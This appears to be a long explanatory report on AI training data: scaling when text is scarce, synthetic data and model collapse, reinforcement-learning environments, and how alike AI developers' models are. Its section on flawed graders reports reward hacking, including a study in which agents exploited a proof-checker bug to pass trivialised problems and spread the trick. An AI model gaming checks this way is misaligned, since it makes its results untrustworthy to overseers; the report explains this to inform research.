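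Another approach changes what the model learns to predict. A diffusion language model fills in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, so each epoch trains it on different predictions from the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated R* at about 500 for such models, compared with 15 for standard ones. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that diffusion models overtake standard ones when text is limited. It reported that adding noise to a standard model's training helps, but not enough to match diffusion models.

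Later work suggests that the comparison was unfair to standard models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that standard models can match it with suitable training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, at 3.60 against 3.88 for the standard model. With strong weight decay, the standard model did slightly better, at 3.42 against 3.48. Hiding some of the standard model's input brought a further gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. So far, developers don't seem to need a different kind of model to get more out of repeated text.

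### Permission to use the text

Some human-written text is unavailable to AI developers because websites restrict its collection. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages not to collect. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used web dataset. Within about a year, sites accounting for 5% of its text, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources, had fully barred AI crawlers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

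These restrictions probably affect the freshness and quality of the data more than the amount. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, and developers keep copies of pages they collected earlier. Even if developers lost 28% of all usable text, the date at which compute-optimal training runs need the whole stock would come only about six months earlier. But the sites that block crawlers include many news organisations, whose new articles are hard to replace.

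Copyright law adds a cost that is still uncertain. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If a book has 100,000 tokens, that is $30 billion per trillion tokens, and no company could buy tens of trillions at that price. However, the payment was for past piracy, and ordinary licences cost much less. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth over $250 million over five years. Large companies can easily afford such deals, but smaller developers may not be able to.

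Private text is the largest unused source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. If developers added both to the public web, they would run out of text only a year and a half later. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of this text, because doing so would violate users' privacy, the quality is probably low, and competing companies control different parts.

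### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, was a much smaller improvement on its predecessor than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The article cited a shortage of good text as one reason. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The next month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because there is only one internet.

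GPT-4.5 was better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but expensive for what it could do. OpenAI reported that it scored 71% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. The much cheaper o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 80%. More pretraining still helped, but OpenAI could now get more for its money from reinforcement learning.

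The disappointment can be explained without a shortage of text. Even with unlimited text, using ten times GPT-4's compute lowers the loss by only about 2% under the original fit of the Chinchilla formula, and by slightly less under the corrected one. Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens that year, a small part of the estimated 100 trillion, which is also evidence against a general shortage. Particular kinds of text, such as difficult mathematics or well-written code, could still have been running short.

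Pretraining has since recovered, at OpenAI and elsewhere, which would have been much harder if the world had run out of text. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, credited better pretraining and post-training and called the improvement as large as any the team had seen. He had an interest in saying so, but developers have also kept paying for larger runs. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is nearly 50 times that of GPT-4, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of it went into pretraining. Any compute used after pretraining would have needed far less human text. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems were enough to generate trillions of tokens for reinforcement learning.

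## Data made by experts, models and simulated tasks

A developer that runs short of human-written text can choose more carefully from what it has, pay people to write more, or use AI models to produce new material. Each option requires compute or money. Researchers have measured the benefits of the first most carefully.

### How much compute better text saves

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, compared ways of selecting web pages by training more than 500 models on 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP each. The researchers' own method starts with practice questions from ten standard tests. A program ranks 10 million sampled pages by how close their meaning is to each question, and each page's score is its best rank for any question. A simpler program then learns to predict these scores for the full collection, and the researchers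 keep the top tenth. To reach the same accuracy as models trained on this selection, models trained on unfiltered pages needed 4.7 times as much compute, and models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a leading filtered dataset, needed 2.1 times as much.

Choosing pages that resemble a test could improve scores on that test and little else. When the researchers used 39 other tests to select pages, the models still matched or beat those trained with existing methods. Targeting the ten tests directly gave the best scores on them but weakened the models' broader abilities, so "quality" partly depends on what a developer wants the model to do. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-Baseline, reported a larger reduction in compute. Its model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, although the two models differed in more than their data.

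Larger training runs need looser filters, because strict ones leave too little text for large models. In the Apple study, runs of 10^20 FLOP did best with the top 3% of pages, while the trend suggests about 30% for runs of 10^23 FLOP. DCLM-Baseline, for example, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, and a compute-optimal run with GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute would have to repeat them about 15 times.

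Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter training data at all. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, the web archive, with five filtered versions of it. Their smallest model did better with most of the filters than without filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. Even adding web pages with their words in random order lowered the error of a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

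They estimate that above about 10^30 FLOP, training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would work better than training on only the text that one standard filter keeps. That is roughly a thousand times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, a gap that would take five years to close if compute grew fourfold each year. The estimate is a long extrapolation from models of at most 7 billion parameters. If they are right, filtering saves compute today but will matter less as text becomes scarcer.

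This also means that the stock of usable text could grow. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text. If large models could use all of it, and the rest were as useful as the best fifth, the stock would be five times as large as that fifth alone. Compute-optimal training runs would then need the whole stock a little over two years later than they otherwise would. Lower-quality text is less useful, so the real gain would be smaller.

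### Text written by experts and by models

AI companies also hire specialists to write worked solutions, compare answers and set problems, and other specialists have to check the results. According to Miststack's *RL Environments*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, has estimated that Meta's spending on the later stages of training rose from less than $1 million for the first LLaMA to $10–20 million for Llama 2 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1, which had a team of about 200 people.

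Experts can't replace the web as a source of training data, because their writing is too expensive. If an expert costs $100 an hour and writes 1,000 tokens in that time, a trillion tokens cost $100 billion. But ten million tokens cost only $1 million, so experts can supply the relatively small sets of problems that reinforcement learning needs. Epoch AI expects the most valuable material to be hard problems with easily checked solutions, and data that addresses models' specific weaknesses, such as in programming languages with little public code. However, people may struggle to write useful examples for a model that is already better than they are.

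Models can write far more text than people can. OpenAI has an estimated capacity of 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it would take ten days to produce as many tokens as Villalobos and colleagues estimate there are in all the good text on the web. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. If one model writes text to train another of the same size, the writing adds about a third to the compute used for training. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the writing takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

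Making the text useful is harder. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models to compare web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model made the first kind by rewriting existing pages in clearer English or as questions and answers, and the second by writing new textbook chapters from outlines. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on textbooks was notably worse. But a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same error as web text alone five to ten times as fast when there was plenty of data.

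The gain might be smaller for a leading developer, since Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text for comparison, and a good filter may provide some of the same benefit as rewriting. A generator larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text, which limits the computing power the method needs. However, the largest models trained in the study had only 3 billion parameters, and projections to larger ones were less favourable to synthetic text.

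*It's All Training* (2026), a study led by the French company Pleias, used only synthetic text. The researchers started with about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote varied questions about each passage, and another answered them using that passage and a related one, so the source text served as a check on the facts. In a fifth of the examples, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. The finished dataset contained almost 80 billion tokens.

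A 600-million-parameter model trained on the synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia pages or educational documents, even though the researchers had given those two extra training in how to answer questions. The synthetic-text model was weaker than other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, which is unsurprising given how few articles its training text was based on. It also learned from the output of much larger models, including one with 12 billion parameters. The developer of the best model has no stronger model to learn from, but many other developers can benefit from this kind of help. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model.

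### Whether training on model output causes collapse

If every model learned from the output of earlier ones, small errors could build up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from all of them. If it is, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

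To test this, the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. They then had it continue each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next generation of the model. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from about 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about translation into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

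Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. In one version, each model's output replaced the previous dataset, and the error rose with every generation. In another, they added the output to all the earlier data, and the error stayed the same or fell. The extra data alone doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when a purely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate.

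They also worked out why in a simple case where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each model's output replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the output is added to the old data, generation i adds at most 1/i² of the first model's error, because new output makes up a shrinking share of the data. The total error is therefore never more than 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. The table shows the total error as a multiple of the first model's.

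| Generation | Output replaces old data | Purely synthetic dataset that grows | Output added to old data (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) gives further theoretical support for keeping the old data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two papers address different questions. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with an equal amount of purely real data, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer that has already used all the good human text has no more of it to use instead of synthetic data.

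Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. One definition counts any increase in error as collapse. Another requires the error to grow without limit, and Shumailov's language models didn't meet it because their perplexity levelled off.

The results of the original experiments are also more alike than their titles suggest. By the tenth generation in Gerstgrasser's setup, only a tenth of the data is original, and keeping that same share nearly prevented the damage in Shumailov's experiment. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively, although its proof of collapse covers only models that replace all their data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists keeping enough real data among the main remedies.

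Adding new data to old is closer to what developers do. They keep copies of the web pages they collected earlier, and *It's All Training* describes laboratories adding synthetic text and digitised books to their web data. Developers also select and check synthetic text, a step missing from both experiments. The evidence from larger models is mixed but far from catastrophic. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from training on rewritten pages, but mixtures with generated textbooks produced some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. They tested only one generation of training, so rare knowledge could still disappear gradually while average scores improve. In Gerstgrasser's experiment with pictures of faces, even the models trained on the old data as well as the new stopped producing details such as glasses.

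### Why tasks with automatic checking escape the shortage

A training environment for reinforcement learning contains a task, the software needed to attempt it and a grader. For a programming task, the environment might include a copy of a project with a bug, and the grader might run tests on the repaired code. Mathematics and programming tasks came first, but the use of office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets is growing rapidly, according to an Epoch AI guide based on interviews with people in the industry.

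People supply the problems and a grader, and the model uses computing power to generate most of the data itself. Suppose it solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts. If it tries 500 times, about five attempts will succeed, and a reliable grader will find them. The training program can then make the model more likely to use the methods that worked, even though nobody has written a solution.

Graders' mistakes matter more as problems get harder. The table shows how many of the accepted answers are correct if a grader accepts every correct answer and a small share of the wrong ones.

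| Model's success rate | Grader accepts 5% of wrong answers | Grader accepts 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

A grader that is right 95% of the time is good enough for problems the model can often solve. At the limit of the model's ability, where the model rarely answers correctly, most of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. Proof checkers and software tests can have very low error rates, so hard problems in mathematics and programming can still yield useful data. For a business strategy or an essay, the grader is usually a person or another AI model, and experts may disagree about the right answer. An AI judge can help with easier cases but is less useful for hard ones, where new data would be most valuable.

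Checking results can also be slow. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, while progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. Five hundred attempts at a programming problem might take an hour, but five hundred attempts at designing a drug would each require laboratory work. A computer simulation helps only to the extent that it predicts the laboratory result.

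The environments are another cost. dcre's *Understanding Reinforcement Learning Environments*, a summary of Epoch AI's guide, mentions that Anthropic might spend $1 billion on them. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the compute for one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. A commenter on the post thinks this estimate is 10 to 100 times too low.

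If compute costs that much per task, a badly designed task wastes far more money than was saved by making it cheaply. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses this argument to predict that laboratories will buy fewer, better tasks. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if laboratories agree. But Epoch AI's interviewees also said it was hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality. Long jobs are even harder to simulate, because a month of work might require a very long exercise with realistic colleagues and customers.

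Developers would need fewer environments if training models on checkable tasks also made them better at other kinds of work. Chan and colleagues call whether this happens the key question about data, and they leave it open. The evidence so far is indirect and not very encouraging. In the time-horizon results, progress sped up mainly on mathematics and programming, but those trends don't separate the effect of skills carrying over between tasks from everything else that changed. To test this directly, researchers could give one of two identical models extra training on only code and mathematics, then ask experts to compare the two models' essays, plans or advice without knowing which model wrote them.

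### How flawed graders turn training into gaming

Random mistakes by a grader mostly waste compute, but many mistakes follow a pattern that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit. This is called reward hacking. Epoch AI's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as an important measure of an environment's quality.

An experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI training tools, shows how the incentive works. The visible task was to write exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words, each starting with a different letter. The researchers also gave a secret bonus for using a particular word, and calculated the total reward as

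reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

where w is the weight of the bonus. If w is 0.3, a perfect answer without the word earns 0.7. An answer that includes the word but gets only 80% on the visible task earns 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. The model doesn't need to know about the bonus. If the word appears by chance in some of its attempts, those attempts score higher, and training makes the word more likely.

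A grader with a bug accidentally rewards a model for exploiting it. More training gives the model more chances to find the bug, and then more practice at using it. Harder problems make this worse, because attempts to solve them properly rarely earn a reward.

AI agents can cheat even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the study think the agents who objected could have contained it if they had been able to alert the research team.

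Genewein and colleagues suggest that loopholes in graders could limit AI progress, because developers have to find and fix them faster than increasingly capable models find new ones. On tasks beyond human ability, developers also can't check a grader simply by comparing its verdicts with an expert's.

### Why DeepMind expects friction rather than a wall

Genewein and colleagues think the data shortage will probably slow AI progress but not stop it, because developers can run a model for longer and train the next one on its best answers. They accept that a model can get worse if it repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered output. But if developers keep only the best answers, each round can start from a better model than the last.

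DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in this way. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them to find better ones. Training on the results improved the network, which made the next search more effective. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could do something similar, helped by conversations with millions of users and by simulations. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks.

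The argument is strong for games, where the rules determine the winner. For language models, it depends on good graders, so it is convincing for programming and mathematics but much less so for subjective work.

Genewein and colleagues also worry that models trained on human writing may learn to combine human concepts without learning to form new ones. They call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. More synthetic text wouldn't help if all of it used the same concepts. A model might have to learn from direct observation and experiments, which can't go faster than the chemical reactions and living organisms they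 involve.

Recent mathematics counts against a strong version of this claim. The DeepMind report mentions AI-written proofs about the limits of quantum computers and about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This shows that models trained on human ideas can discover things people didn't know. But people had posed those problems, and a proof can often be built from existing concepts. The results are weaker evidence about whether AI could invent something as new as calculus, or whether it could do so in a science where no computer can check the answer.

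### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. Removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The removed material evidently mattered, since the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% without it. But the model still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that material. General programming skill is one likely source, because finding a flaw in software takes much of the same knowledge as repairing it. Some useful security material may also have remained in the training data.

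The comparison with the predecessor can't show which change produced the improvement, because a new model may also differ in its compute, its training methods and the rest of its data. Kimi K3's starting score of 33% may also have been low for a model of its general level. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and that K3's weak hacking results are consistent with this. If copying raised K3's other scores more than its hacking ability, part of the later improvement was hacking ability catching up with the model's general level.

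To measure the value of the removed data, Moonshot would have to train two models, identical except that only one was trained on that data, and test both on several kinds of hacking. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about transfer to subjective work, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded, as it can check whether a program runs.

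## How alike AI developers and their models are

How alike AI developers are depends on whether one compares their teams, their model designs or how their models behave. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as the US science adviser alleges, the two models probably behave alike in some ways even though different teams built them. Two companies can also use the same design and end up with models that behave differently.

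| What may be alike | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Most laboratories study large language models | Topics of published papers |
| Architecture and training method | Two models have the same kinds of layers | Technical reports and published weights |
| Data and hardware | Two developers train on the same web archive with the same chips | Company disclosures |
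| Model behaviour | Two models choose the same wrong answer | Tests of the models |

"Homogeneity" has another meaning in writing about AI takeoff, a possible period of very rapid AI progress. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used it in a 2020 post for how alike the advanced AI systems of that period would be, and especially whether they would all be equally safe. He expected them to be very alike, because most organisations would rather license or copy the first such system than risk an expensive failed training run. Another researcher replied that systems could share algorithms but differ in the data used to adapt them to particular tasks, so writers should always say what the systems have in common. Hubinger's meaning covers finished systems and their safety, but not how many different ideas developers try while building them.

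### Whether AI research has narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, collected 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted online before peer review, of which about 100,000 concerned AI. A program sorted the vocabulary of the AI abstracts into more than 500 topics, such as recommender systems and medical imaging. The researchers then measured diversity in three ways:

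balance = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Rao–Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Weitzman diversity = total distance between topics, whatever their size

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is short if they often appear in the same paper. The researchers also used other versions of each measure. The table compares the three measures in a field with only two topics.

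| Field | Balance | Rao–Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the papers on each topic, distance 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 90% of papers on one topic, distance 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Half the papers on each topic, distance 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

If deep learning came to dominate the field while a few people kept working on every other approach, the first two measures would fall and the third would hardly change.

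Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and then mostly levelled off too. Other ways of selecting the papers and topics gave similar results, though some showed a decline. These results are better evidence that AI research stopped broadening than that it narrowed.

Klinger and colleagues compared companies with universities and other institutions by repeatedly sampling 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on language, computer vision, online recommendations and the hardware behind deep learning, and dealt less often with health or the social effects of AI.

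The evidence on individual organisations is weaker. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, companies tended to be narrower than other institutions that published as much, but only three of the 12 estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity are more than two standard errors from zero. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so prestige may matter as much as profit. Two narrow companies can also differ from each other, for example if one studies only vision and the other only language. The samples of 1,000 papers are better evidence of similarity because they show that companies as a group cover fewer topics than everyone else.

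Later studies mostly find growing concentration. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from conferences and journals into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012, then less equal until the data ended in 2021, which the researchers suggest may be due to deep learning. This conflicts with the rise in diversity that Klinger's team found between 2012 and 2017. One possible reason is that few AI researchers posted papers online before 2012, so part of that rise may reflect new groups starting to do so.

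A third study covers more recent years but a wider field. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differs. From 2015 to 2025, the difference shrank almost steadily in computer science, though slightly more slowly after 2021, and barely changed in physics and mathematics. They attribute the decline in computer science to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI. However, the difference would also shrink if AI became a larger part of computer science while AI research itself stayed equally varied. If AI's share grew from 30% to 60%, for example, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%.

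Research at AI conferences has shifted towards language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five of the largest. Until 2022, fewer than 340 a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of accepted papers, up from less than 4% in 2022. But a popular topic may still contain many different ideas, since a paper on making language models cheaper and one on using them in chemistry can both have this keyword.

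### Which parts open-weight models share

Published papers reveal little about what companies build. Open-weight models are more informative, because anyone can inspect their architecture, the arrangement of parts in the network. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 still are to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All three are Transformers, stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Raschka regards several changes since GPT-2 as minor refinements, including a new way to represent a token's position and a more efficient mathematical function in the feed-forward part.

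According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, all the leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are mixtures of experts, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many of their layers have a set of small feed-forward networks, called "experts", where GPT-2 has a single large one. The models differ more in their attention mechanisms.

| Model | Attention | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
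| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Latent attention, which stores compressed data about earlier tokens | 8-bit training, a new way to assign tokens to experts |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Grouped-query attention, in which parts of a layer share stored data | Fewer and larger experts than DeepSeek's |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Latent attention | More experts than DeepSeek's, a new optimiser |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens | A new reinforcement learning system |
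| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot's delta attention in 69 layers, DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 | Sparse attention replaces the latent attention of Kimi K3 |

All of these kinds of attention save memory or computing time, which matters most for agents that must read long records. Delta attention differs most from the original Transformer. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the summary can lose details. Moonshot therefore combines delta attention with layers that can look up individual tokens.

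Much of the resemblance comes from open copying. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* says that Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's architecture, and that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Rivals have also used Moonshot's ideas. GLM-5.3-Flash, a later Z.ai model, combines Moonshot's delta attention with DeepSeek's designs (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*). So developers do try different architectures, but their rivals may soon copy the ones that work.

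Two companies could use nearly identical networks and still choose different text, problems and graders for training, so similar architectures don't show that their training is similar. The weights of an open-weight model are public, but its training data and much of the training process usually aren't.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose even less about their closed models. Outsiders don't know how many parameters the latest models have, what kind of attention they use or what data they learned from. They can measure a model's speed, price and answers, but different designs could produce the same results. Open-weight models are only a rough guide to how closed ones are built, even though Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed closed models by just four months on average since January 2026. A closed-model developer could be using a better architecture that it has kept secret, or the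 same one as everyone else.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Behaviour is easier to compare because researchers can put the same questions to open and closed models. But good models agree mainly because they are right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on at least 81% of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It compares more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 of the models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would match 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, pairs drawn from 349 models matched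 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

The two results are closer than they look because the Hugging Face questions have more options, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on HELM, and 34% on Hugging Face.

The researchers then estimated which features of a pair go with higher agreement, holding the others constant.

| Difference between pairs | Hugging Face | HELM |
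|---|---|---|
| Both models from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Both models with the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not known |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, the similarity of two models' errors depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. As models improve, their errors may therefore be growing more alike, even when different companies build them. There is no HELM figure for the effect of architecture because many of the models are proprietary.

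Some of this effect could come from the tests. Both leaderboards use questions based on MMLU, and a few of MMLU's official answers are wrong. When two strong models both answer such a question correctly, the comparison counts this as a shared mistake. Random choice is also a low standard for comparison, because both people and models pick some wrong options more often than others.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Asking several models for a second opinion helps much less when they make the same mistakes. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

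### Models that write the same things

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or suggesting ideas, which leave more room for variety than multiple-choice questions. They collected 26,070 of these requests from real conversations with chatbots and chose 100 for the main test. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, with settings that encourage variety.

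The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases.

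Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but two answers to the same request inevitably share a subject and a format. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models may reflect little more than the shared request, while 0.82 is harder to explain that way.

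Some of the similarity survives the criticism. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, and the pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. The evidence also partly supports the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang's team described two groups of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. In the answers the team shared with the critics, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving, which is even more uniform than two groups would suggest. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects the critics tested, and they also found that rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied.

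Neither study compared the models with people, but Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creative tasks are much more alike than different people's answers.

### Why similar outputs don't prove similar methods

Models built in different ways can still give the same answer because they were trained on the same material. If most English writing compares time to a river, both an LSTM and a Transformer will learn to predict the comparison. Accurate models also agree wherever a question has one right answer. So similar outputs can't show whether two developers use the same architecture, run the same experiments or pursue the same ideas.

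In the HELM data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Unlike 60% agreement, a match this close is hard to explain by shared web text alone and suggests a common origin.

Models trained by similar methods can also behave differently. A company can train one base model to be a cautious tutor and a copy of it to be a blunt code reviewer. The two models would share almost all of their training, but their conversations would have little in common.

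### What makes developers and models alike

In the Hugging Face results, average models from different companies with different architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, 27 points more than chance. Sharing a company and an architecture added only about 14 points. This suggests that most of the excess agreement comes from something nearly all the models have in common, such as the web text they learned from or the way the questions were written.

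Shared training text is a plausible main cause of the similarity between models, since many developers start from Common Crawl or similar collections of web pages. Later training may remove more of the variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that AI graders matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed. Competing developers that train their models to score well with such graders may all push them towards one widely accepted style.

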